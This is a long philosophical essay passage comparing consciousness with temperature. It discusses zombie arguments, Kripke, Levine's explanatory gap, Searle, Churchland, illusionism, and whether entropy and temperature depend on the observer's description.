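A commenter in the 2008 thread asked readers to imagine a physical duplicate of the cosmos in which the earth goes round the sun exactly as Kepler's laws require, but there is no gravity. Whether this makes sense depends on what "gravity" means. If it is only a name for the pattern in how the planets move, the duplicate is as absurd as a gas without a temperature. But if gravity causes that motion, the duplicate is coherent but very strange, because the planets keep to their orbits for no reason.

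Chalmers disagreed with Yudkowsky on a similar point when he joined the thread. He objected that Yudkowsky had presented arguments against epiphenomenalism as arguments against zombies, and that epiphenomenalism is much easier to argue against. Chalmers accepts that zombies are possible without accepting epiphenomenalism, because he thinks their possibility leaves three views open: consciousness acts on matter from outside physics, it does nothing (epiphenomenalism), or it is the inner nature of matter. Even a conclusive argument against epiphenomenalism would leave the other two views standing.

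Yudkowsky held that zombies are possible if and only if epiphenomenalism is true, because a zombie world has to contain every cause of everything that an outside observer could detect. If consciousness helps make a neuron fire, then a world without consciousness lacks one of the causes, and its philosophers write papers about consciousness "for literally no reason". He thought that people who imagined such a world hadn't imagined it fully.

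Suppose, though, that consciousness acts by selecting among outcomes that quantum mechanics leaves open, as Chalmers suggested it might. Then there could be a world in which the same outcomes occur by luck instead, throughout Anna's life. This would be extremely improbable, but every particle would be where it is in our world, and no physical law would be broken. Another commenter described a less far-fetched version, in which consciousness has effects but something else could have had the same effects.

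A world can be a physical duplicate of ours without duplicating all the causes in it. Yudkowsky is right that consciousness would have no effects if there could be zombies in a world that duplicated both the physical facts and the causes. But the argument against materialism only needs the physical facts to be the same, and Chalmers is right that consciousness might still have effects in our world if zombies were possible in that sense.

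The view that consciousness is the inner nature of matter goes back to Bertrand Russell, and Chalmers calls it type-F monism. Physics describes how mass resists acceleration, but not what the thing that resists is like in itself. Perhaps it is a kind of experience, or some simpler ingredient of experience. If so, consciousness is involved whenever one particle pushes another, and physics needs no new forces. A zombie world would then have the same interactions between particles, but its matter would have a different inner nature.

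Yudkowsky found this view harder to assess. If nothing could be real unless it were made of experience, he wrote, then the zombie world would be a structure that doesn't exist. But if the structure would still be real without the experience, he thought the view amounted to property dualism again. He added that he was still confused about this. Chalmers thinks the view has a serious problem, because nobody knows how the tiny experiences of many particles could add up to one person's experience of tasting a lemon.

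Yudkowsky also claims that if consciousness is epiphenomenal, zombies are possible. This fits the epiphenomenalism in Huxley's whistle analogy, provided that the laws linking experience to brains could have been different. An epiphenomenalist who thought the laws of nature couldn't have been otherwise would have to say that zombies are impossible. The claim also doesn't fit Stephen's weaker kind of epiphenomenalism. The fiveness of five billiard balls has no effects beyond those of the balls, but it can't be removed without adding or removing a ball.

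## The feeling of heat and the motion of molecules

Philosophers were comparing the mind with heat long before Stephen compared consciousness with temperature. In this debate, "heat" means roughly whatever makes a thing hot, though physicists use the word for energy that passes from a hotter thing to a colder one. The example appealed to people who believed that mind and brain are one thing, because scientists had already shown that something we feel with our skin is the motion of molecules. Their opponents thought the comparison failed because of the feeling of heat.

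### Before heat was motion

In *Heat vs. Motion*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes how different heat and motion once seemed. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out the greatest efficiency a heat engine could have, while believing that heat was a fluid called caloric. Mechanics was already an advanced science, so Carnot could know a lot about both heat and motion and still regard them as separate properties of matter.

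Suppose a physicist from the future had told Carnot that wherever there is heat there is motion. Carnot might have taken this as a law connecting two things, by which fast motion creates caloric and caloric pushes on pistons. He could easily have imagined a world in which that law didn't hold, just as the chemist could picture atoms without heat. Richard Feynman, who could derive the equations of heat from those of motion, would have found such a world incoherent.

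Yudkowsky admits that explaining how two things could be the same is harder than saying that they may be. Even "heat is motion" needs qualifying, because the motion of a whole object doesn't make it hotter. A commenter explained that the atoms of an iron flywheel heated by flames jostle their neighbours in a vast number of different ways, while those of a cold, spinning flywheel share a single motion.

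Carnot's case refutes one bad argument against answer (c), the argument that experience looks too unlike particles to be physical. But it gives no positive reason to think consciousness will turn out as heat did. Commenters under the essay pointed this out, and one said the analogy didn't help a physicalist.

### The identity theory

In 1956 U. T. Place proposed that consciousness is a process in the brain, much as lightning is a motion of electric charges. J. J. C. Smart defended the same view three years later. Neither was making a claim about what words mean. People talked about lightning for thousands of years without knowing about electricity, so being able to talk about pain without knowing anything about the brain doesn't show that pain is something other than a brain process.

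Smart argued mainly from simplicity. If experiences were something beyond brain processes, basic laws would have to tie each kind of experience to an enormously complicated arrangement of nerve cells, and he thought such laws would be unlike any others in science.

According to *Kripke on Mind Body Identity* (2015), identity theorists saw no more problem in identifying pain with the stimulation of C-fibres than in identifying heat with molecular kinetic energy. C-fibres are thin nerve fibres that carry pain signals from the body to the spinal cord, so their firing can't be all there is to pain. Polger and Sufka recommend reading "C-fibres" in these discussions as a placeholder for whatever neuroscientists eventually find.

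The theory still needed an explanation, without mentioning how anything feels, of why one brain process is a pain and another is a thirst. Thomas Nagel described the usual answer in a review for The New York Review of Books: a brain state counts as thirst because dehydration typically causes it and it typically makes people want to drink. Kim analyzes temperature in the same way, by its causal role.

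### Kripke's argument

Place and Smart thought that pain was a brain process but might not have been one, just as Benjamin Franklin invented bifocals but might not have. In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke (1980) denied that identities are contingent in this way.

Kripke calls a term *rigid* if it picks out the same thing in every possible situation in which that thing exists. "Benjamin Franklin" is rigid. "The inventor of bifocals" isn't, because someone else could have invented them. If two rigid terms name the same thing, they do so in every possible situation in which it exists, since nothing can fail to be itself. Kripke argues that "heat" and "molecular motion" are both rigid, so if heat is molecular motion, it could not have been anything else. He argues the same for "pain" and "C-fibre stimulation".

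So far the two cases match. But both identities seem like they could have been false, and Kripke thinks we can explain this away only for heat. We identify heat by a sensation, which he calls S. Someone who thinks that heat might not have been molecular motion is really imagining that something else produced S, or that creatures with different nerves didn't get S from a fire. Both are possible, but neither is a case of heat without molecular motion, and a fire would still be hot if no one were there to feel it.

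An identity theorist who tried the same explanation for pain would say that you are imagining C-fibres firing without anyone feeling it as pain, rather than C-fibres firing without pain. But these two situations are the same. People feel the motion of molecules through the sensation S, but they don't feel pain through some further sensation, so anyone who has a sensation exactly like pain is in pain.

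Kripke also imagines God creating the world. God can make heat just by setting molecules moving, and making creatures feel it is a separate task. God can make C-fibres fire just by creating creatures that have them and stimulating the fibres, but making the firing feel like pain, rather than a tickle or nothing, seems to take more work. If it really does, the pain and the firing are distinct.

Kripke's contrast between pain and heat depends on using "pain" for the feeling. Pains can arguably go unfelt, as when a runner notices a blister only after the race. If "pain" meant the bodily state that normally causes the feeling, it would be like heat and the contrast would disappear, but the same question would arise about the feeling, which is what "consciousness" means here.

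Kripke also says that pain might have occurred without C-fibres. Gozzano (2022), in *Blocking Kripke's Argument Against the Type-Identity Theory of Mind*, replies in part that nobody can establish what it takes for two people's experiences to be the same, so nobody can show that people with the same experience could differ physically. This reply doesn't help with the case that matters most for answer (c), a duplicate of Anna with the same brain and no pain.

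Kripke's argument challenges the premise that no duplicate of Anna could lack her pain, without relying on claims about prediction or causes. We can tell the eighteenth-century chemist that he is imagining moving atoms that don't *feel* hot, but we have no equivalent explanation for someone who imagines Anna's brain without the pain. Chalmers's conceivability argument relies on the same contrast. Kripke concedes that the failure of the usual explanation is "no proof that no moves are available", so materialists can still look for another one.

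### Levine's explanatory gap

In *Materialism and Qualia*, Levine (1983) thought that Kripke had noticed something important but drawn too strong a conclusion from it. A materialist can insist that pain is C-fibre firing, whatever we seem able to imagine. But Levine argued that even if this identity is true, it doesn't explain pain as fully as the identity of heat with molecular motion explains heat.

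Like Kim and Chalmers, Levine treats heat as whatever plays a certain causal role. He says our notion of heat consists entirely of this role, so once we understand how the molecules fill it, we have nothing left to ask about heat.

C-fibre firing can fill the causal role of pain too, but our concept of pain also includes how it feels, and nothing about the firing makes it fit that feeling better than some other. The same is true of colours. We can just as easily imagine the brain activity of someone looking at a red apple occurring with the colour experience they have when looking at a cucumber. Levine called this an explanatory gap.

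Part of heat's role is to produce sensations of warmth, and Levine agrees that molecular motion doesn't explain why warmth feels as it does. He says this is the same explanatory gap, since it concerns the experience of warmth and not the heat in the object.

He also asks why the link between brain and feeling should need explaining at all. As far as he knew, nobody could derive the strength of gravity from anything more basic, and he was content to accept it as a brute fact. He answers that brute facts of that kind belong at the most basic level of physics. Consciousness appears only in highly organised systems, where a materialist shouldn't expect to find new basic facts.

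The gap makes it hard to know which identity is true. Suppose aliens with hydraulic nervous systems show every sign of pain when valves called D-valves open inside them. They aren't in pain if pain is the firing of C-fibres, but they are if pain is "C-fibres firing or D-valves opening". Levine can't see what evidence would decide between these identities, because we can't tell from the firing which of its features matter to the feeling.

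Functionalists identify pain with a state defined by its causal role, whatever material fills that role. They might hope this avoids the problem, but they would have to say how closely a system's organisation must resemble ours for it to be in pain. Block had asked, for instance, whether the nation of China would be in pain if its people were organised to fill the role.

Levine's argument counts against the premise of answer (c) that someone could work out from a record of Anna's particles that she was in pain. It doesn't challenge two other premises of that answer, that the physical facts fix her pain and that her pain is a physical property. If he is right, pain and temperature could both be physical, although we could deduce only the temperature.

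Consciousness may not be the only thing that can't be reduced to microphysics. *Is phenomenal consciousness really a special case in science?* argues that molecular structure and quasi-particles (disturbances in a material that behave like particles) can't be either, even though they depend on the physical. But the paper also denies that consciousness supervenes on microphysical properties, so a defender of answer (c) can't accept all of its claims.

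### Searle on what reduction leaves out

According to John Searle, physicists could easily reduce heat to molecular motion because they set aside how hot things feel. That feeling had been part of what people meant by "heat", but physicists kept the word for the motion that causes it and treated the feeling itself as an effect on observers. Nagel wrote in his review of Searle's *The Rediscovery of the Mind* that "the reduction depends on our having left it out". We could likewise use the word "pain" for a pattern of nerve firing and set aside how pain feels, but then we would leave out what we wanted to explain.

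Searle thought consciousness was irreducible, but he rejected dualism. He held that brain processes cause consciousness and that it is a higher-level physical feature of the brain, as liquidity is of water. No single H₂O molecule is liquid, but liquidity isn't an extra ingredient. He treated the irreducibility of consciousness as a trivial result of how we choose to define things. *Searle on consciousness and dualism* objects that he could say this only by changing what philosophers ordinarily mean by "reduction".

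The comparison with liquidity faces the problem Searle himself had raised about heat. McGinn, in *Searle on Mind and Brain*, questions whether consciousness relates to neurons as liquidity relates to molecules. Anyone who understands how molecules slide around one another can see why they make a liquid. Nagel objected instead that Searle had called physical things objective and conscious states irreducibly subjective, so it is unclear what he added by calling conscious states physical, apart from showing his dislike of dualism.

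Searle therefore partly agreed with Nick's sentence. He thought consciousness is a feature of a physical system as a whole, but he didn't think anyone could deduce it from an outside description. He also denied that a computer has it just by running the right program, any more than a simulated storm gets anyone wet.

### Churchland's replies

The philosopher Paul Churchland thought that Searle had mistaken ignorance for a discovery about the world. In a 1994 review of *The Rediscovery of the Mind* for the London Review of Books, he took Searle's argument to be that John knows his mental states by introspection but doesn't know his brain states that way, so they must be different. This reasoning must be bad, because it also leads to the false conclusion that temperature isn't mean molecular kinetic energy. John knows an object's temperature by touching it, but he doesn't know its mean molecular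 kinetic energy that way.

Searle had said he meant instead that pain itself has subjective features and brain states don't. Churchland replied that this assumes what Searle had to prove, since the question is whether the features we notice in introspection are features of the brain.

He also argued that what a reduction leaves unexplained need not be nonphysical. Statistical mechanics doesn't explain how heat feels, how it affects the gross national product of Peru, or how it affects the cholesterol in bluebird eggs, yet nobody infers that the last two effects are nonphysical. We need further theories to explain them, and we need a theory of the brain, which scientists had only begun to build, to explain the feeling of heat.

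This seems right, though incomplete. Physicists' silence about sensations is no evidence that sensations are nonphysical. But we already know that a further theory connecting heat with Peru's economy would be about crops, machines and how much people work. Levine argued that we can't see how a further theory of the same sort would explain a feeling.

Churchland also thought Searle's position unstable, because Searle wanted consciousness to be both a natural product of the brain and irreducible to it. In the familiar cases where small things produce a large-scale property, Churchland argued, they also constitute it. Compressing a gas raises its temperature, but the temperature *is* the molecules' average kinetic energy. He compared Searle's mistake to one in an early microwave cookbook, which said that microwaves agitate the water molecules in food, that the agitation causes friction, and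 that the friction creates heat. This explanation treated the heat as a further effect of the molecules' motion, when the motion already was the heat.

Churchland developed the reply in "The Rediscovery of Light" (1996), in which he imagined a critic who denies that light could be electromagnetic waves. The critic adapts arguments that Searle, Jackson and Chalmers had used about consciousness. He says he can imagine a universe that is full of electromagnetic waves but completely dark, and that a person who had never seen light could learn all about the waves and still not know what light was like. He concludes that physics leaves out the luminous nature of light. We know that light is electromagnetic waves, so the critic must be wrong, and Churchland asks why the same arguments should work any better for consciousness.

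William Dowling had already made the obvious objection in a letter to the London Review of Books about the earlier review. Physics can adequately explain a sunset, he wrote, but his consciousness of the sunset remains unexplained. Kripke would say much the same about the critic, who imagines a dark universe full of waves but is really imagining that nobody *sees* anything, which is possible. On this view, the critic is wrong about light but right that seeing it is something further. Churchland's parallel therefore shows that such arguments can mislead people, but not that they mislead us about experience. It helps answer (c) against anyone who treats the gap as proof of dualism, but it doesn't restore the full comparison with temperature.

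### Phenomenal concepts

Some materialists say we can't deduce facts about pain from physical facts because of the way we think about pain. On their view, we have special *phenomenal concepts*, which we get by having experiences and which connect directly to those experiences.

Brian Loar compared such concepts to an ability to recognise things. A visitor to a desert might learn to spot a certain plant ("there's another one of those") without knowing its name or anything about its biology. Botanists could describe the same species in terms the visitor would never connect with it. Loar thought that we recognise our own experiences in a similar way, but not by some further appearance they have. This gives materialists an alternative to the explanation that Kripke ruled out. They can say that we have two unconnected ways of thinking about one state, so it always seems possible to have the state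 under one description and not the other, even though it isn't.

Papineau's *Reply* makes a similar point with names. We can't deduce from the physical truths alone that Tully (Cicero) had brown hair, even though his hair was physical, because we can use the name "Tully" without knowing which of the physically described people he was. But, as with Mark Twain, someone who had all the physical facts could work out who bore the name. We still need an explanation of why all the physical facts wouldn't be enough in the case of pain.

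Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, poses a dilemma for anyone who tries to explain the gap between physical processes and experience by a special feature of our concepts. The dilemma starts from the question of whether we can conceive of physical duplicates of us who lack that feature.

- If we can, then physics doesn't explain C, and the materialist has exchanged one gap for another.
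- If we can't, then zombies have C as well. But zombies don't know what pain is like, because they have no pain, so C can't be what explains our knowledge of it.

According to Closer To Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, Levine similarly objects that appeals to phenomenal concepts tend to move the problem elsewhere, because our first-hand acquaintance with experience is also hard to explain in physical terms.

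Materialists have replied on both points. Some accept that C has its own gap if we describe it as contact with an experience, but say their theory predicts this, because the description uses a phenomenal concept. Others say that zombies *are* in our position as long as we describe that position neutrally, since they too have states that they can recognise but can't deduce from physics. Neither reply would convince a dualist, but they do show that materialism is consistent with the gap, and its defenders may not need to show more than that.

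Papineau doesn't think that the lack of a deduction explains why the gap troubles us. He thinks plenty of identities involving names also can't be deduced, and they don't trouble anyone. He notes that once we learn that water is H₂O, we don't go on asking why there is water when there is H₂O, but we still ask why C-fibres hurt. Papineau (2011) concludes that the impression of a gap comes only from a stubborn intuition that dualism is true. We ask why C-fibre firing "gives rise to" pain because we still picture pain and the firing as two things.

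Under this defence, as under type-B materialism, answer (c) still lacks the premise that someone could work out Anna's pain from the record of her particles. Argon's temperature is different, because no special concept prevents anyone from calculating it.

### Illusionism

Levine ended his paper by saying that the only way he could see to escape the problem and remain a materialist was to deny or dissolve the intuition behind it. Illusionists, the type-A materialists who say that nothing has the extra quality, do this. They include Dennett and Keith Frankish, who popularised the name. They say that the brain represents its own states in a simplified and misleading way, so people sincerely believe that their experiences have private, indescribable qualities. On this view, scientists have to explain why there seems to be more to pain than what it does, but not the extra quality itself.

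The usual objection, from Kripke and Searle, is that something can feel hot when it isn't, but if it seems to Anna that she is in pain, she is in pain. Illusionists answer that "seems" has two meanings. If it means that Anna has an experience with a certain feel, the objection is correct but assumes what illusionists deny. If it means that her brain represents her as having such an experience, and so disposes her to believe and say that she has one, the representation can be false. Illusionists don't deny that Anna suffers, in the sense that she is in a state she badly wants to end.

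Many people find this impossible to believe, and the objection has force, since Anna could doubt almost anything more easily than her pain. But illusionism preserves the comparison with temperature better than the appeal to phenomenal concepts does. It has to explain only what a brain represents and what it makes a person say, and someone could in principle work out both from the particles.

For an illusionist, "consciousness" may no longer refer to what most people meant by it. Carnot wrongly thought that heat was a fluid, called caloric. We still say that heat exists because what drove his engines was real, though it was not a fluid. An illusionist can say the same about consciousness if the word mainly stands for what the brain does when people see, suffer and talk about it. If the word stands for the felt quality itself, then on the illusionist's view it refers to something that doesn't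 exist, like caloric. Anna never had that quality, on this view, so a perfect simulation of her would not have it either.

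## Whether a macroscopic property depends on how we describe the system

Answer (c) assumes that a system is either conscious or not, however anyone describes it. Hardly anyone would say that whether a person has a toothache depends even partly on who is describing them. Temperature may not fit this assumption as well. A hot stove burns everyone who touches it, but the general definition of temperature relies on entropy, which depends on how we group microscopic states, and some physicists have concluded that the entropy of a gas depends partly on who is describing it.

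### Where the kinetic formula fails

The formula that gave 94.4 K for Rahman's argon applies only to atoms that obey classical mechanics, and the carbon atoms in a diamond don't. They are light and held in place by stiff bonds, and quantum mechanics keeps them vibrating even at absolute zero. Putting the kinetic energy of those vibrations into the formula would give roughly 800 K for a diamond at 0 K.

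Radiation can have a temperature even though it contains no atoms. Suppose we pump the argon out of the tank and keep the walls at 600 K. The walls glow in the infrared, and the radiation that fills the tank is also at 600 K. A cold stone hanging inside would warm up until it reached 600 K. Light has no mass and always travels at the same speed, so we can't get its temperature from ½mv². We get it from how the energy is spread over wavelengths. That distribution peaks at about 4.8 thousandths of a millimetre at 600 K, and at twice that wavelength at 300 K.

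Many atomic nuclei act as tiny magnets, which have less energy when they point along a magnetic field than when they point against it. If ten nuclei can each point only one way or the other, with an energy difference of ε, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible arrangements. Someone who can measure only the total energy can work out how many nuclei point against the field but not which ones, so they treat all the arrangements with the same number as a single macroscopic state, which is called coarse-graining.

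| Nuclei against the field | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangements | 1 | 10 | 45 | 120 | 210 | 252 | 210 | 120 | 45 | 10 | 1 |

The entropy of each group is k_B times the natural logarithm of its size. Going from two nuclei to three adds energy ε and raises the number of arrangements from 45 to 120, so the entropy rises by 0.98 k_B. Since 1/T = dS/dE, the temperature is about ε/k_B. Going from seven to eight also adds ε, but the number of arrangements falls from 120 to 45, so the entropy drops by the same amount and the temperature is about −ε/k_B. A gas can't reach a negative temperature because its atoms can always move faster, which opens up more states.

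Nuclei at a negative temperature are hotter than anything at a positive temperature, not colder than absolute zero. If they pass energy to an ordinary body, both their entropy and the body's increase, so energy keeps flowing out of them.

In 1951 the physicists Edward Purcell and Robert Pound produced this state in a crystal of lithium fluoride. They put the crystal in a strong magnetic field, so that more of its nuclei pointed along the field than against it. Then they moved it to a weak field and reversed that field faster than the nuclei could turn. When they returned the crystal to the strong field, most of the imbalance remained, but now more nuclei pointed against the field than along it. The nuclei took several minutes to give up their extra energy and return to normal, while the rest of the crystal stayed at about room temperature.

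A gas, a diamond, a tank of radiation and a set of nuclei have very little in common physically, but the definition by entropy gives each of them a temperature. This counts against Kim's suggestion of splitting temperature into a separate property for each kind of system. If we put the argon back and add a diamond, the gas, the diamond and the radiation will all end up at 600 K. It would be odd for three separate properties to always come out equal.

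So a single property can have many physical bases and still be a legitimate physical property. This supports the view that an octopus or a machine might feel pain without having nerve cells like ours, but it gives us no way to find out whether they do. Purcell and Pound could say that the nuclei had a temperature, and even that it was negative, because their definition of temperature didn't mention moving atoms. We have no such definition of pain to apply to Levine's aliens with their D-valves.

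### Four balls in a box

The shared definition uses entropy, so it shares entropy's problem of depending on how we group a system's states. We grouped the states of the ten nuclei by total energy because that was all somebody could measure, and a different measurement would have given different groups.

Rovelli (2013), in *Relative information at the foundation of physics*, imagines a box of balls that are white or black and also charged or neutral. Suppose there are four balls, one of each combination, with two places on the left of the box and two on the right, so there are 24 possible arrangements. Consider an arrangement with both white balls on the left. Someone who sees only colours will place it in a group of 4 arrangements, all with both white balls on the left. A colour-blind person with an electrometer, which detects charge, will find one charged ball on each side and place the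 same arrangement in a group of 16.

The entropy is therefore k_B ln 4 (1.39 k_B) for one person and k_B ln 16 (2.77 k_B) for the other, although the balls haven't moved, and Rovelli says both people are right. If both charged balls were on the left instead, the two people would swap answers.

### Two kinds of argon

The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought that entropy in general depends on how we describe the system. *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies* (Jaynes, 1965) gives the example of a crystal of Rochelle salt. An experimenter might control its temperature and pressure, or its temperature, strain and electric polarisation. Each choice gives an entropy that is a function of different variables, and Jaynes says it is meaningless to ask for the crystal's entropy before choosing the variables.

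*The Gibbs Paradox* (Jaynes, 1992) makes the point with argon. Jaynes supposes that there are two kinds of argon, identical except that only one dissolves in Whifnium, an element nobody has discovered yet. Until someone discovers it, physicists will say that mixing two samples of argon at the same temperature and pressure changes nothing. Afterwards, they will say that mixing equal amounts of the two pure kinds under those conditions raises the entropy by nR ln 2, where n is the total number of moles and R is the gas constant. Every atom follows the same path on either account. Jaynes concludes that energy is a physically real property of the exact state and that entropy can't be. He says something close to this happened when isotopes were discovered.

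The mathematician Harold Grad (1961) had a similar view, and blamed much of the confusion in the subject on the belief that there is only one entropy. He suspected that this belief had theological origins. By contrast, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, whom *Researchers in an Entropy Wonderland* (2017) quotes, wrote that entropy in thermodynamics is supposed to describe an objective property of a body's state, as temperature does.

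Jaynes's argument about entropy extends easily to temperature. *Entropy and Temperature*, a forum post, argues that probability is in the mind, entropy is a function of probabilities, and temperature is a derivative of entropy, so temperature is in the mind too. It cites Yudkowsky's remark that a glass of hot water is cold, in a genuine thermodynamic sense, to someone who knows the state of every molecule, because that person could extract electricity from it and leave an ice cube.

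### Why temperature may be objective anyway

One reply is that the choice of grouping often makes almost no difference. In *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics*, Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues (2019) define the entropy of a gas using the logarithm of the volume of exact states that "look macroscopically the same" as its actual one. They admit that this phrase has no unique precise meaning, but they think the arbitrariness matters less as the number of particles grows. For a litre of argon at 300 K and 1 atmosphere, the logarithm is about 4.5 × 10²³. If one physicist's groups are a million times larger than another's, their logarithms differ by about 14.

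Goldstein and colleagues also reject the idea that entropy measures an observer's ignorance. They point out that a gas has an exact state even if nobody knows it, but doesn't have a probability distribution in the same way. Their argument seems right about how finely to divide the states. It doesn't deal with Jaynes's argon, where the experimenters differ over which variables to use, because mixing adds ln 2 to the logarithm for every atom in the litre, about 4% of the total.

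Robertson and Prunkl (2023), in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, accept that entropy is relative to the resources someone has, but deny that this makes it subjective. Suppose Alice can tell the two kinds of argon apart and Bob can't. With half a mole of each at 300 K, Alice could use membranes that let only one kind through to get up to about 1,730 joules of work out of the mixing. Bob can't get any. Both are facts about what certain equipment will do to certain gases, and Alice and Bob can agree on them. Robertson and Prunkl compare this with special relativity, where the time between two events depends on the frame of reference, but everyone agrees on how long it is in a given frame. They conclude that thermodynamics is objective, though not fundamental.

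Rovelli answers that the other physical systems a system interacts with determine which of its macroscopic properties matter. If a gas touches only a thermometer and a piston on a spring, then only its energy, volume and pressure affect them, and thermodynamics correctly describes what happens whether or not anyone is watching. He says that "hot" objectively describes how the Sun affects the Earth, but not the Sun's exact state.

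Likewise, a person who knew where every molecule in the glass of water was would still scald a finger in it, because a finger doesn't respond to each molecule separately. They could treat the water as cold only if they had machinery that responded to individual molecules. Even then, they might gain nothing overall. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information raises entropy somewhere by at least k_B ln 2, so the machine would raise entropy when it erased its records of the molecules. Philosophers dispute the proofs of this principle, but Robertson and Prunkl note that although people can now manipulate single molecules, the maximum efficiency of engines hasn't changed.

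Temperature also depends less on the description than entropy does. Alice and Bob disagree about the entropy of mixed argon by a fixed amount, which stays the same if they heat the gas. Temperature depends only on how entropy changes with energy, so they get the same temperature. The lithium fluoride crystal did have two temperatures, but because of its physics rather than anyone's choice of description. The nuclei share energy among themselves within about 10⁻⁵ seconds but take minutes to share it with the vibrating atoms, so for a while they behave like a separate body with its own temperature. During that time, we have to specify whether we mean the temperature of the nuclei or of the vibrating atoms.

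### Whether pain could be relative

None of this makes temperature objective in quite the way that consciousness seems to be. Suppose that Anna has a toothache. A gas can have one entropy relative to what Alice can control and another relative to what Bob can, but it makes no sense to say that Anna is in pain relative to Alice and not relative to Bob. Her pain doesn't seem to be relative to a thermometer or a piston either. If temperature is objective only in the way that a length of time in a given reference frame is, then pain seems to be objective in a stronger way, and the comparison between consciousness and temperature fails.

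A defender of answer (c) can reply that Anna's brain does its own coarse-graining. Whether a nerve cell fires depends mostly on the voltage across its membrane and hardly at all on where each ion is, and the next cell responds only to the firing. So if Rovelli is right that physical interactions determine which variables matter, the interactions among Anna's own cells could determine which ones matter for her pain. This seems a good answer to the objection that her pain would depend on an observer. But a thermostat also responds to coarse features of its surroundings, and the reply doesn't explain why some of these interactions involve pain.

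### Vague edges

There is also no sharp minimum size for a system to have a temperature. The typical fluctuation in temperature, which was 2.8% for 864 atoms in contact with a large body, is 19% for 20 atoms and 82% for two. A gas rushing out through a burst valve has no single temperature.

Many people think consciousness can't be like this. A pain may be so faint that Anna barely notices it, but it is still a pain. It seems there either is something it is like to be her at a given moment or there isn't, with nothing in between.

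Brian Tomasik, who writes the website Reducing Suffering, rejects this. He thinks "conscious" is a label for a loose cluster of things, like "table". If people eat a picnic off a flat rock on a beach, there is no further fact about whether the rock has become a table. He says the same about simple minds. In his view, the particles in an insect or a computer move as they do, and we have to decide which of those movements to call conscious. He thinks that decision is partly moral, because it settles whose suffering we care about.

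Adriano Mannino objected, in a discussion with Tomasik, that he knows what pain is by pointing inwardly to it as "this". Tomasik answers that minds all differ, so pointing doesn't work for them as it would for electrons, which are exactly alike. If "this" meant exactly what is happening in Mannino, nobody else would ever be in pain. If it covers anything broader, someone has to say how similar another mind must be to count as being in pain.

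This answer is weaker than it looks, because Mannino could reply that what matters is how similar the states feel, and that this is a fact of nature whether or not we can measure it. Tomasik would deny that there is any such further fact, but that denial is part of the type-A view he started from.

One can accept that consciousness has vague boundaries without going as far as Tomasik. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald, but a man with no hair is bald whatever anyone calls him. Similarly, consciousness might have borderline cases even though Anna, with her toothache, is clearly conscious. The premise about description would then hold for her but would not settle whether some insects are conscious.

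The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that there probably are borderline cases of consciousness. Animals evolved and human embryos develop by small steps, so unless everything is conscious or nothing is, either there is a grey area or some tiny physical change makes experience appear all at once. He grants that we can't imagine a borderline experience, but he thinks it is unfair to demand that we do, because anything we imagined from the inside would be a definite experience. That is a fair point, and it removes the main reason for insisting on a sharp line. Many people still can't make sense of a borderline experience, and the comparison with temperature doesn't help them, because nobody ever expected a definite answer about the temperature of two atoms.

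### A theory on which nature picks the scale

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, keeps the sharp line. It assigns any group of interacting elements a number that measures how much the group's causal powers go beyond those of its parts. One can calculate this number for the same brain at many scales, from molecules to large regions, and over time steps of different lengths. The theory counts as conscious only the group and the scale at which the number is highest. This maximum is a fact about the system, so nobody has to choose a coarse-graining. In small model systems, the maximum sometimes comes at a coarse scale rather than the finest one.

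But this makes consciousness less like temperature. The left half of the tank and the whole tank both have a temperature. On Tononi's theory, a group that overlaps with the group with the most integrated information has no consciousness of its own. A slight change in the connections could therefore move the maximum to another group and end the first group's consciousness, which is the kind of sudden jump that Schwitzgebel finds hard to believe.

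### What selects the aspect

Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in *Flat Physicalism*, try to treat temperature and consciousness the same way. They call the complete physical state of a system its microstate. A true partial description of the microstate picks out what they call an *aspect* of it. Mathematically, an aspect can be any function of the particles' positions and velocities. The volume of a gas is an aspect of the gas, and a sensation of heat is an aspect of a brain. An aspect exists whether or not anyone describes it, so on this view Anna's toothache doesn't depend on a description, even though we would use one to pick it out.

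On this view, cases of multiple realisation must involve some shared physical fact. Some philosophers have suggested that an ideal gas, a gas whose molecules attract each other and a set of nuclear spins have nothing in common that we could call temperature. The second gas is a poor example, since the kinetic formula worked for Rahman's argon, whose atoms also attract each other. Even if the suggestion is true, Hemmo and Shenker say that the cases might belong together because each brings the same measuring device to the same reading. The shared physical fact would then be in the device. Similarly, stop signs made in different ways may have nothing in common except their effect on us.

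They argue that sensations can't get their unity in this way. If human pain and alien pain had nothing physical in common except an observer who classed them together, then Anna would have a toothache because of something happening in that observer. Without an observer, there would be only a list of the states that count as pain. If the list is itself physical, it belongs in the description of the system. If it isn't, then even a demon who knew every physical fact couldn't tell who was in pain, which is dualism. So physicalists have to say that all pains share a physical aspect.

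Tomasik would accept something close to the conclusion Hemmo and Shenker find absurd, since he thinks insects and people fall under one word because we classify them that way. Functionalists can accept the demand for a shared aspect and say that this aspect is a pattern of organisation. How much the demand rules out depends on what counts as an aspect. If any function of the microstate counts, one could define a function that equals 1 for human and alien pain and 0 for everything else, so the two would always share an aspect. Hemmo and Shenker notice this and say they mean *relevant* aspects, which would explain why the cases belong together. But they have no test of relevance for pain like the one dS/dE provides for temperature.

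They also ask why only a few of a microstate's infinitely many aspects appear in our experience and our sciences. They answer that our sense organs respond to only some aspects, and that only some aspects change in a regular way. The same particles on the same paths can appear deterministic when measured with a crude instrument, random with a finer one, and lawless with one that groups the states differently. We notice temperature because our skin responds to it and because it obeys simple laws.

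This explains well enough why temperature stands out among the aspects of a stove, but not what makes one aspect of Anna's brain a toothache when another, such as its total mass, feels like nothing. Like type-B materialists, Hemmo and Shenker hold that an identity needs no explanation, but nobody has discovered which aspect of the brain is identical to a toothache. They write that a demon who knew every particle, and was told which ones made up a person, could calculate which features of the surroundings that person was sensitive to. To find the toothache by calculation, the demon would also have to know what makes an aspect of the brain a toothache.

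## Whether anyone could read consciousness off the record of a simulation

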